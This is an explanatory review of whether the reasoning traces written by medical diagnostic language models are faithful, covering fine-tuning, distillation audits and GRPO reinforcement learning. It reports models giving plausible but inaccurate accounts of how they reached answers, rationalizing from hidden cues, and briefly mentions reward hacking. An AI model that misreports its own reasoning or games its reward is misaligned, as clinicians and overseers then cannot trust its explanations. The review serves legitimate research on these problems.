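# Faithfulness of diagnostic explanations from reasoning language models trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

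## What makes a diagnostic explanation faithful

Some language models write out their reasoning before they name a disease, and doctors and patients may take that text as the reason for the diagnosis. The explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the model's answer. Checking whether an explanation is medically correct does not show whether it is faithful, because it may accurately describe faulty reasoning that the model used, or give correct reasoning that the model did not use.

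A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. Developers train reasoning language models to write extended intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of how medical language models reason, gives OpenAI's o1 series as the typical example. The explanation a reader gets may be the trace itself or a shorter summary that the model writes with its answer.

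Diagnostic tasks come in several forms. Exam questions are the easiest to score. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with a known correct option. Other tasks start from a radiology report, which describes a scan in words, or from clinicians' notes on a patient. *Dementia-R1* (2026), for instance, uses unstructured clinical notes, though its model predicts the course of dementia instead of diagnosing it.

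Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning produce most of these models. SFT adjusts an existing model's parameters to make it more likely to reproduce a set of example texts. For diagnosis, the examples are usually cases followed by written reasoning and an answer, and in distillation a stronger model writes them. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may depend only on whether the final diagnosis is correct, as it often does in medical work with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores several answers to the same question against each other. Neither procedure, in its basic form, checks whether the written reasoning produced the diagnosis.

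### A dementia case

In an invented example, a patient's MRI report describes severe atrophy (shrinkage) of the left anterior temporal lobe and milder atrophy of the hippocampus. The report's header shows that a language clinic requested the scan. The model has to choose between Alzheimer's disease and three subtypes of frontotemporal dementia, a group of disorders that begin with a decline in behaviour, personality or language. The subtypes are the behavioural variant, the nonfluent variant (speech becomes effortful) and the semantic variant (patients lose the meaning of words).

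The correct answer here is the semantic variant of frontotemporal dementia, which classically involves severe atrophy at the front of the left temporal lobe. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that frontotemporal dementia typically causes focal atrophy in the frontal and anterior temporal lobes, with an asymmetry that depends on the subtype. The hippocampal atrophy could also suggest Alzheimer's disease, which mainly affects the medial temporal area, where the hippocampus lies, according to *Deep grading for MRI-based differential diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and Frontotemporal dementia* (2022). Some patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia also lose tissue in the anterior temporal lobe.

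*An Explainable Diagnostic Framework for Neurodegenerative Dementias via Reinforcement-Optimized LLM Reasoning* (Zamai, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) describes software that measures brain structures on an MRI scan, compares their volumes with norms for the patient's age and sex, and reports the deviations in graded terms such as "mild" and "severe". A language model reads the report, writes its reasoning between two tags, and then ranks the possible diagnoses.

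### Faithfulness and its neighbours

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers had often conflated the two. A model trained to imitate human explanations will tend to write plausible ones, but this training doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

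"Reasoning process" is a vague term for what happens inside a neural network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) interpret it causally in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. On their account, the stated steps must affect the answer, so a step played no part if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The answer must also depend on the stated reasoning, rather than on some other factor that the text rationalizes afterwards. Finally, the text must include every critical factor, but it need not report every internal computation, since a simplified causal account can still support understanding.

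Barez and colleagues add a fourth criterion, soundness, meaning that the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning. They concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then describe all four criteria as jointly necessary. The concession seems right, since a faithful report of a bad argument has to include its flaws.

Causal faithfulness in this sense is easy to confuse with three other properties:

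- Evidence grounding: the patient's record or a cited source supports each claim in the explanation.
- Step correctness: a given step of the trace is medically true of the case.
- Trace-answer consistency: the final answer is the one the trace argues for.

Models do violate the last requirement, though it may seem too obvious to need a name. *Critique of impure reason* reports that clinicians who examined the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's traces on licensing-style questions found, among other failures, cases in which the trace supported one option but the model picked another.

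In the dementia case, each property can fail while the other three hold.

| What the model wrote, and what produced its answer | Causally faithful | Grounded | Steps correct | Trace and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trace cites the left temporal atrophy and the answer is the semantic variant, but the words "language clinic" produced that answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trace and answer both rest on the atrophy being on the left, but the software behind the report had swapped left and right | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
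| The trace includes trouble naming objects, which the patient does have and which influenced the answer, but the record never mentions it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The trace leads to the semantic variant, but the answer is Alzheimer's disease, with a summary that cites the hippocampal atrophy, which did produce it | Yes (the summary) | Yes | Yes | No |

The language-clinic explanation is the troublesome one. It contains no mistakes, so a neurologist who checks it against the report and a textbook will find nothing wrong. The problem appears when someone deletes the words "language clinic", runs the model again and gets a different diagnosis. It also appears, with worse consequences, when a patient with Alzheimer's disease comes through the language clinic and the model misdiagnoses them.

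An explanation can be faithful even if its medical reasoning is poor. Suppose a model follows the rule that any hippocampal atrophy means Alzheimer's disease, and gives that rule as its explanation. When the diagnosis is wrong, a reader can see why and can guess which other patients the model will misdiagnose. When the trace serves as the explanation, a mismatch between trace and answer implies unfaithfulness. If the trace argues for the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia and the answer is Alzheimer's disease, that argument did not produce the answer.

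Medical papers use "faithful" more loosely. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), training for "faithfulness" means training the model to support its claims with citations and to claim only what the evidence entails. *FaithMed* (2026) calls reasoning "faithful" when its steps rest on supporting evidence and its answer agrees with those steps. *Clinical-R1* (2025) assesses "medical faithfulness" partly by how densely the text cites the case, how well it rebuts the wrong options and how much it invents. These properties are worth measuring, but the language-clinic explanation would do well on such measures, since it cites the record accurately, invents nothing and reaches the answer it argues for.

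Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A panel of neurologists that scores a trace therefore measures its plausibility, and perhaps its grounding and step correctness, rather than its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against scoring faithfulness by comparison with correct answers, because a method must also work when the model is wrong. An explanation always simplifies, so a search for counterexamples will nearly always find one. They therefore prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between tasks and even between single inputs.

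### Two paths from the case to the answer

A case can influence the diagnosis in two ways. It can shape the reasoning trace, which then shapes the answer, or it can shape the answer directly, in which case the trace may contribute little to the answer. Both can happen at once, in any proportion, which is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Writing the reasoning trace before the answer allows the trace to influence the answer, but does not guarantee that the model uses the first route. When the model writes "semantic variant", its input still contains the whole MRI report, including the words "language clinic", followed by the trace. The model computes the answer from both. It also still has access to the internal states it computed while reading the report, before it wrote any reasoning.

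Zamai and colleagues are more optimistic. They contrast their system with methods that justify a decision after the fact, and call its explanations "causally grounded" because the model generates them on the way to the diagnosis. In the main text, they support this with diagnostic accuracy and a qualitative reading of the traces, in which the model does compare the candidate diagnoses in anatomical detail. They report no test there of whether altering a trace changes the diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg warn more generally that the claim that a method is interpretable by design needs the same testing as any other.

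For each scan, the system's software writes three differently worded reports, and the model answers each one three times. The system selects the most common top diagnosis and shows the reader one trace picked at random from those that agree with it. Even if every trace fully determined its own answer, the displayed trace would account for only one of the nine votes. If the vote was close, the reader could not learn from that trace why other runs produced a different diagnosis.

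Medical AI papers often rely on reasoning traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on models that write out their reasoning and used GPT-4o to classify them from excerpts. About 22% of the papers made a central claim that depended on the written reasoning being an account of the model's computation or a safeguard. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 (40%) did. The 40% figure is rough because the medical sample is small and the classifier was a language model.

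There is fairly good evidence that the direct route exists, though much of it comes from outside medicine. Barez and colleagues describe silent corrections, such as when a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. The 13 cannot have come from the written calculation. They also discuss work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described carrying digits, as taught in school. That explanation is correct arithmetic and quite plausible, but it leaves out part of the model's computation.

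*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reasoning models decide to call an external tool before they write their trace. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations could predict the choice with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite choice, behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. After a flip, the model often gave reasons for the new choice in its trace instead of arguing against it.

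The prediction alone would be weak evidence. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that reading an answer off a model's internal states does not show that the model has settled on it, since the signal may instead concern what the model is about to write. The intervention is stronger evidence. Still, choosing whether to call a tool is simpler than choosing between four dementias, and a model may well need its written steps more for the diagnosis.

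An answer can depend heavily on the reasoning trace without depending on what a reader finds there. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds on a technique that copies a model's internal state from one run into another. With it, Mehrafarin and colleagues could recover the correct answer from the states of a trace that had ended in a wrong one. So when a model writes about the temporal lobe, its internal states may carry information that the words do not express.

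### Explanations and physicians' accuracy

How much of this matters in clinical practice depends on how doctors use explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, taken from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series, from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. They entered their diagnoses as free text. A control group of 24 worked without a model. The rest saw uncorrected advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

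| Format of the advice | Radiologists | Model's own accuracy | Gain over control, in percentage points (95% interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five, briefly justified | 30 | 65% (first item), 80% (any item) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
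| Step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step format produced a clear gain over the control group. It also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the ranked list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues think the written reasoning helped radiologists notice when the model was wrong.

Their figures support that only in part. Radiologists given step-by-step explanations followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than those given ranked lists, but about as many as those given a diagnosis with almost no explanation. When the model's diagnosis was right, radiologists in the step-by-step group accepted it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was also right and 94.0% of the time if it was not. The quality of the reasoning seems to have made little difference to whether they accepted the diagnosis.

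The comparison is also confounded because the model scored slightly better with the step-by-step prompt than with the single-diagnosis prompt, so the step-by-step group received better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all formats were right or all were wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this restriction also discards the cases where advice could make the most difference. A regression on all cases that adjusts for the correctness of the advice still favours the step-by-step format (P = 0.016 against the single diagnosis). It is reasonable to believe that the format has some benefit, but the size of that benefit is uncertain. The experiment covers one specialty and 20 written vignettes, did not measure harm to patients, and used a general model with a prompt, not one trained to reason about diagnoses.

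The experiment also did not test whether GPT-4's explanations were faithful, and better decisions by doctors would not show that they were. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Step-by-step explanations could likewise help doctors without being faithful, if they merely read better when the diagnosis is right.

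LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, said when it announced the results that such explanations can "render the AI's assumptions visible". That is true only if the explanations are faithful. The paper is more careful, and notes that other researchers have found explanations to be unfaithful and therefore of little help in verifying a model's reasoning. A radiologist can still use an unfaithful explanation as a list of findings to check on the scan. In the language-clinic case, that check would confirm the right diagnosis but would not warn the radiologist that the model might misdiagnose the clinic's next patient.

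## Fine-tuning on written reasoning traces

Models usually first learn to write diagnostic reasoning through supervised fine-tuning. For the dementia case, the input would be the MRI report, and the model might learn to reproduce a paragraph that weighs the four candidate diagnoses and ends with "semantic variant".

### What the loss rewards

Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the target text a low probability. Kwon, Ong and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Clinical Reasoners* (2024), applied the method to Alzheimer's disease. Their loss is the negative log-probability of the written reasoning and the diagnosis, given the patient's description. With *x* for the case, *r* for the trace and *y* for the diagnosis, the loss for one example is

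*L* = −log *P*(*r*, *y* | *x*) = −log *P*(*r* | *x*) − log *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*)

The second form follows because the model writes the trace before the diagnosis. The loss is a sum over the tokens of the target, where each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

A trace may run to hundreds of tokens and the diagnosis to only a few, so most of the loss usually comes from the wording of the trace. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the trace is true. A model that prefers "right" where the target has "left temporal lobe" is penalized for one improbable token, just as it would be for preferring "shows" where the target has "demonstrates". If the target contains a false claim, the model lowers its loss by learning to make that claim.

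The last term, −log *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*), matters most for faithfulness. It falls when the model gives the correct diagnosis a higher probability, whether the model infers that diagnosis from the trace or directly from the case. Suppose most patients from the language clinic in the training data have the semantic variant. The model can then learn to diagnose from the words "language clinic" while learning, through the other term, to write about the temporal lobe.

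A gain in accuracy does not show which of these the model has learned. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wadhwa and colleagues on student models, which learn from a teacher's texts. Students could still gain accuracy when the reasoning in their training examples was shuffled or reduced to a few key tokens.

### Where the traces come from

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher solves each training case and the developers keep the traces that end in the correct answer. The teacher writes each trace before its answer, so the trace may have helped produce the answer, but this filter does not check the steps. *MedReason* (Wu, Deng et al., 2025) points to an example in the training data of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model trained on GPT-4o's traces. The question is which common treatment for acute respiratory distress syndrome,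 a severe form of lung failure, research has not shown to work. The reference answer is inhaled nitric oxide, but the trace concludes that early steroids are not very effective, which contradicts published findings.

Clinicians' reasoning is harder to collect in quantity. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extracted it from published case reports, using language models to select suitable reports from 98,994 and convert them into 14,489 cases. Each case lists the reasons the report's authors gave for the diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 100 of the cases and found the reasoning steps true to the report and clinically relevant in 93%. Each student model then turned the lists into continuous traces for its own training, so that no stronger model could add its own knowledge.

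Fine-tuning on these traces raised the single-attempt accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 16.1% to 27.8%. Its reasoning recall, Wu and colleagues' term for the share of the clinicians' reasons that a model's traces mention, rose only from 45.1% to 48.5%, though that of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 32.4% to 48.6%. Reasoning recall measures agreement with clinicians. It does not penalise false reasons that a model adds, and models with longer traces tended to score higher. Clinicians also know the diagnosis when they write a case report, so the reasons they give may be tidier than the thinking that led to the diagnosis.

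Developers can also give the teacher the correct diagnosis and ask it to justify it, which yields a trace even for cases the teacher would get wrong. Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-4 a text description of each patient, including MRI findings and a cognitive test score, along with the true label (Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or normal cognition). GPT-4 then wrote reasoning that led to the label. A student based on LLaMA2 7B reached 71.5% accuracy on test patients, compared with 68.4% for GPT-4 without the label.

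In an analysis by Kwon and colleagues, two radiologists examined 32 of the rationales GPT-4 had written for incorrect diagnoses and found no medical errors in 75% of them. In those cases, either the rationale's true statements supported the wrong diagnosis or the diagnosis did not follow from them. The analysis does not show which explanation applies in each case.

*MedReason* prompts GPT-4o to write a trace from the question, the labelled answer and the shortest paths between them in a medical knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. One path links difficulty walking to ataxia (poor coordination) and then to medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. Basing the trace on recorded facts should make its steps more likely to be correct. Wu and colleagues kept only the traces from which a language model could recover the answer, about 32,000 of 45,000, but a trace could pass that filter by simply stating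 the answer.

### Justifications written from the label

When a teacher model writes a justification from the label, the justification is post hoc because the diagnosis is already in the teacher's input, so the reasoning cannot have produced it. The text may still be medically correct, well grounded in the record and consistent with the answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for training as a mismatch between two distributions. The teacher writes the reasoning *r* given both the case *x* and the answer *y*, from *P*(*r* | *x*, *y*), but the student will have to write it given only the case, from *P*(*r* | *x*).

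*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports that a teacher given a wrong answer in place of the correct label reproduced the wrong answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points above chance. In one trace, the correct option was C but the teacher was given A, and it wrote that A was correct and that this ruled out B, C and D.

Telling a model to hide the answer does not stop its reasoning trace from depending on it. Peng and colleagues measured this dependence by how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token of the trace. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, its traces shared slightly fewer words with the answer, but the dependence rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on their scale. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. The dependence fell to 33.3 when the model first wrote an outline of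 abstract steps, such as planning and inference, and then filled it in.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematics experiment on what a student model learns from such traces. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote solutions to 935 problems under two conditions. In one, it saw only the problem. In the other, it also saw the correct answer and was told to reach it. The researchers kept only correct solutions and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

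On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy that learned from ordinary solutions scored 95.1%, about the same as the original model. The other copy scored 78.9%. It had also learned from its training data to state its final answer early, doing so within the first fifth of its reasoning in 48.7% of solutions, compared with 36.5% for the first copy. Neither copy could see the correct answer during the test. The later steps may still have an effect, since the model may use them to check its early answer.

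Most of the damage came from the instruction to argue towards the answer. When the answer was visible but the instruction was neutral, the loss was only about one point, so the prompts used to produce medical rationales may matter a good deal. On the multiple-choice tests MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, though, the two copies scored about the same. Lee and colleagues did not train on medical cases, but if the pattern carries over, a diagnostic model could learn to argue backwards from an answer without any drop in its exam scores.

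### An audit of distilled medical reasoning

Even when the teacher solves the cases itself, the student's reasoning can get worse while its answers improve. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reasoning traces that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for MedQA training questions, keeping only those with correct answers. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning on 1,273 test questions.

The training improved the model's results on the usual measures. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with a single answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with the most common of 64 answers. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.096 to 0.034.

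The researchers then took one trace per question and split it into steps. They gave another language model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, and instructed it to label each step correct, wrong or uncertain, ignoring tone and confidence. With uncertain steps excluded, the share of wrong steps rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. In the teacher's own traces, the share was 17.3%.

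The distilled model's traces were shorter than the original's, with 43% fewer correct steps (4,058 against 7,081) but about a third more wrong ones (4,113 against 3,117). Much of the rise in the error rate therefore reflects the loss of correct steps. The gap in error rate was still 17.0 points when Jiang and colleagues left out headings and other scaffolding, so the lost steps were not just scaffolding.

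Some traces contained errors even though they reached the correct answer. On the 784 questions where the audited traces of both models ended in the correct answer, the error rate was 22.1% for the original model and 37.5% for the distilled one. A developer who trained another model on the distilled model's correct answers would pass on many of these errors. Readers would also have little sign of them from the wording, because the distilled model used cautious language about as often as the original model.

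Errors seemed to increase most in steps that proposed or compared diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%. But a judge given the answer may mark down a reasonable hypothesis because it turned out to be wrong. When the researchers hid the answer from Kimi, errors in these steps rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, which was not statistically significant. The overall rise was still large, from 28.8% to 46.2%.

#### How much the error rates depend on the judge

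Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with two smaller judges on up to 500 questions. They also gave 150 steps to a clinical expert who did not know which model had written them.

| Judge | Original model | Distilled model | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7% | 17.3% | 6.9% |
| GLM-4-32B, without the instruction to ignore tone | 11.6% | 26.0% | 6.4% |
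| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2% | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| Clinical expert (weighted estimate) | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

Every judge found more errors after distillation, but the error rate they reported for the distilled model ranged from 17% to 50%. Judges differ in their knowledge, in how strictly they read an isolated claim, and in how readily they give a definite verdict. The rates also depend on how the researchers split the text. When they used chunks of sentences, Kimi's rates rose to 60.1% and 77.5%, since each chunk contained more claims that could be wrong. The audit is therefore good evidence that the share of false steps went up after distillation, but it does not establish that half of the distilled model's steps are false.

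The two smaller judges add less support than it appears from the table, because they called 52% to 76% of steps uncertain. If all uncertain steps count as correct, the gap under the instruction to ignore tone shrinks to 1.6 points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan, while Kimi's stays at 18.1. The expert's ratings are a more independent check and give the same order, but one expert and 150 steps are not enough to establish the size of the gap.

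The choice of judge also affects the comparison between teachers. A second student, which learned from the weaker Qwen3-14B, reached 78.8% accuracy in the 64-answer vote, and Kimi found errors in 41.1% of its steps. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a weaker teacher leads to a smaller gain in accuracy and a smaller increase in step errors. However, Hunyuan found about the same error rate in both students (26.4% with the weaker teacher and 26.0% with the stronger one).

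#### Why the answers improved anyway

To find the source of the accuracy gain, the researchers ranked the options for each question by how often the original model had chosen them in its 64 attempts. Distillation corrected the vote on 159 questions and made it wrong on 40. On 123 of the 159, the correct option had been the original model's second most frequent choice. The original model had never chosen the correct option on 48 questions, and distillation corrected the vote on only 7 of them.

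Distillation thus mostly changed the outcome where the vote was already close. A modest shift in probability between a few options can do that without a better explanation of the medicine. The error rate of the reasoning steps rose in all of these groups, including the questions where the correct option had been second.

The same split appeared in other medical tests, but not everywhere.

| Student and test | Accuracy, before and after | Wrong steps, before and after |
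|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (medical questions) | 59.6%, 59.4% | 32.2%, 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8%, 73.6% | 31.2%, 45.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8%, 84.2% | 22.8%, 30.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6%, 67.6% | 56.5%, 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.4%, 92.6% | 6.7%, 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6%, 94.6% | 9.2%, 8.6% |

Mistral-7B began with so little medical competence that training on the teacher's traces improved both its answers and its reasoning steps. In mathematics the error rate rose, but the teacher's traces already had more errors (8.8%) than the original student's, so the rise cannot have come from imitating a cleaner source. On the science questions, the reasoning was short and closely tied to the answer, and the error rate barely changed.

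Jiang and colleagues infer that the risk is greatest when a capable student model can copy the form of expert reasoning but lacks the knowledge to get each claim right, and when the answer does little to constrain those claims. This inference fits the pattern across the tests, but they say they have not identified the full mechanism.

The audit measures step correctness, and the researchers state that it does not measure causal faithfulness. One of their side experiments does bear on how the answer forms. They cut traces off after successive steps, prompted for an answer each time, and recorded the probability of the option the model eventually chose. Before any reasoning, this probability averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the distilled one. The distilled model's lower starting probability counts against the idea that it simply picks an answer and then writes reasoning to justify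 it. But 0.64 is still high, and the average could include many questions on which the model strongly favored its final answer from the start.

### Training on diagnostic criteria

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ConfiDx, a group of diagnostic models fine-tuned on more tightly constrained explanations. The researchers collected diagnostic criteria from professional guidelines in cardiology, endocrinology and hepatology, then annotated hospital notes with the evidence that met each criterion. A system of several language models did most of the annotation, with checks by medical experts. The researchers masked some of the evidence in half of the notes, so that the diagnosis stayed the same but the note no longer met the criteria.

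The models, each with 70 billion parameters, learned to diagnose, to explain the diagnosis, to recognise incomplete evidence and to explain what made the diagnosis uncertain. For the explanations, Zhou and colleagues replaced the token-by-token loss with a soft F1 loss, which compares the model's list of explanations with the reference list item by item and penalises missing and extra items.

Fine-tuning improved both diagnostic accuracy and explanation scores. Before training, the models diagnosed only 20% to 22% of the notes correctly, and training raised this share by more than two thirds. The share of correct explanations started at 45% to 56% and rose by a quarter to almost a half in relative terms. For diseases absent from the training data, the fine-tuned models still had a diagnostic accuracy of only 26% to 29%.

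The explanation scores measure different things from those measured in the audit by Jiang and colleagues. One score counts correct explanations, and three others measure how similar the text is to the reference explanations. Physicians also rated correctness and completeness according to how much of the reference explanation the model had reproduced. All of these measures favour explanations that cite the evidence the criteria require, so they mainly show whether explanations are grounded in evidence and agree with guidelines.

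That may be why the two studies seem to disagree. ConfiDx explanations have about three items per note, each tied to a criterion, which leaves less room for the loose medical claims that Kimi marked as wrong. The ConfiDx models also started with low accuracy, as Mistral-7B did.

None of the scores measures whether the model based its diagnosis on the evidence it cites. Diagnosis and explanation are separate training tasks with separate instructions, so a model could learn to diagnose from one set of cues and cite another. Training on masked notes also teaches the model to keep its diagnosis when some of the evidence is missing. This is sensible because the diagnosis is still the most likely one, but the model may not have needed every finding it cites.

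The masking tests whether the model notices missing evidence. After training, the models recognised 59% to 66% of the incomplete notes, up from at most 6%. Zhou and colleagues report no comparable test of whether the diagnosis depends on the findings in its explanation.

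## Reinforcement learning that rewards the correct diagnosis

Reinforcement learning needs only cases with a known diagnosis, not written reasoning for the model to imitate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, the usual method in medical work, for mathematics problems.

### How GRPO works

Training on one case takes four steps.

1. The current model writes a group of outputs for the case, each with a reasoning trace and an answer. The outputs differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
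2. A reward function gives each output a score, *r*.
3. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage, which compares the output with the rest of its group: *A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of outputs with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens of outputs with a negative advantage become less probable.

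When the reward depends only on the whole output, every token gets the same advantage, from the first word of the trace to the name of the disease.

Two devices limit the adjustment. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the model in its updated form, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the output. The algorithm tries to maximise the average, over tokens and outputs, of

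min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β*D*

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the first part of the expression stops growing once the token is 20% more probable than before. If the advantage is negative, it stops growing once the token is 20% less probable. The second part, *D*, penalises drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *D* is zero when both models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise, and β sets its weight.

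Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a second model of similar size to predict how well an output will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. This substitution seems to lose little, at least in theory. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an ideal method that is given the model's expected score.

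### Six attempts at one case

Suppose a model makes six attempts at the dementia case. An output earns 1 point for the right format and another for the correct diagnosis. Four outputs name the semantic variant and score 2, while the other two name Alzheimer's disease and score 1. The mean is 1.67 and the population standard deviation is 0.47, so each correct output has an advantage of about +0.71 and each wrong one about −1.41. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation would give +0.65 and −1.29.) The format point does not affect the advantages here because all six outputs earned it.

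The four correct outputs may have very different traces. One could cite the severe atrophy of the left temporal lobe, another could rely on the words "language clinic", and a third could invent a finding, such as a small haemorrhage that is not in the MRI report. Each still gets +0.71 on every token, so the update makes the invented haemorrhage more probable along with the correct diagnosis. One of the wrong outputs may have described the temporal atrophy accurately before giving too much weight to the hippocampus, but its accurate sentences still get −1.41 on every token.

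The size of the advantage also depends on how many of the six attempts succeed.

| Correct outputs out of six | Advantage of a correct output | Advantage of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.24 | −0.45 |
| 2 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| 3 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| 5 | +0.45 | −2.24 |
| 6 | 0 | – |

A single correct answer on a hard case gets more than three times the advantage of a correct answer in the original example. That answer may well be a lucky guess, but the update still strengthens whatever reasoning came with it.

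*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises this uneven weighting of easy and hard questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that when nearly all outputs in a group are correct, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it inflates the advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. It also corrects a bias in the original formula, which averages over the tokens of each output and so penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. A group whose outputs are all correct or all wrong provides no training signal about the diagnosis, so some developers train only on groups with at least one of each, as in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025).

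### What an outcome-only reward teaches

This kind of reward is outcome-only, meaning that it depends on the final answer, and perhaps the format, but not on the content of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an influential example. The company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Its developers skipped supervised fine-tuning on reasoning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

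Such a reward can still shape the reasoning indirectly. For a given case, a trace's average advantage depends on how likely the model is to answer correctly after writing it. If one line of reasoning leads to the semantic variant more often than another, training will favour it over many rounds. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model lowers its loss by copying the wording of a trace even if the wording has no effect on the answer.

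But a statement can help the model reach the right answer without being true. An invented finding that points to the correct disease may help as much as a real one, and so may a first sentence that names the disease. Once an early sentence has determined the answer, the findings after it no longer affect the score. Their probabilities rise or fall by chance from one group to the next, and these changes tend to cancel out. Training therefore does not push the model to correct those findings if they are false, or to make them match whatever determined the answer.

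The reward also does not ensure that people can read the trace. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the traces more readable but slightly lowered performance.

Developers have reasons not to judge the content of a trace during training. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models (models trained to score outputs) for reasoning tasks because it found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the developers wanted. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) hypothesizes that a reward model could also discourage honesty about a misleading cue, since the reward model might mistake a true admission for an invention. A rule that checks only the answer does not create this pressure. Other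 developers do reward some properties of the reasoning. For example, the rules for *EMAD* (2026), a system for Alzheimer's disease, also check that the reasoning and the diagnosis agree.

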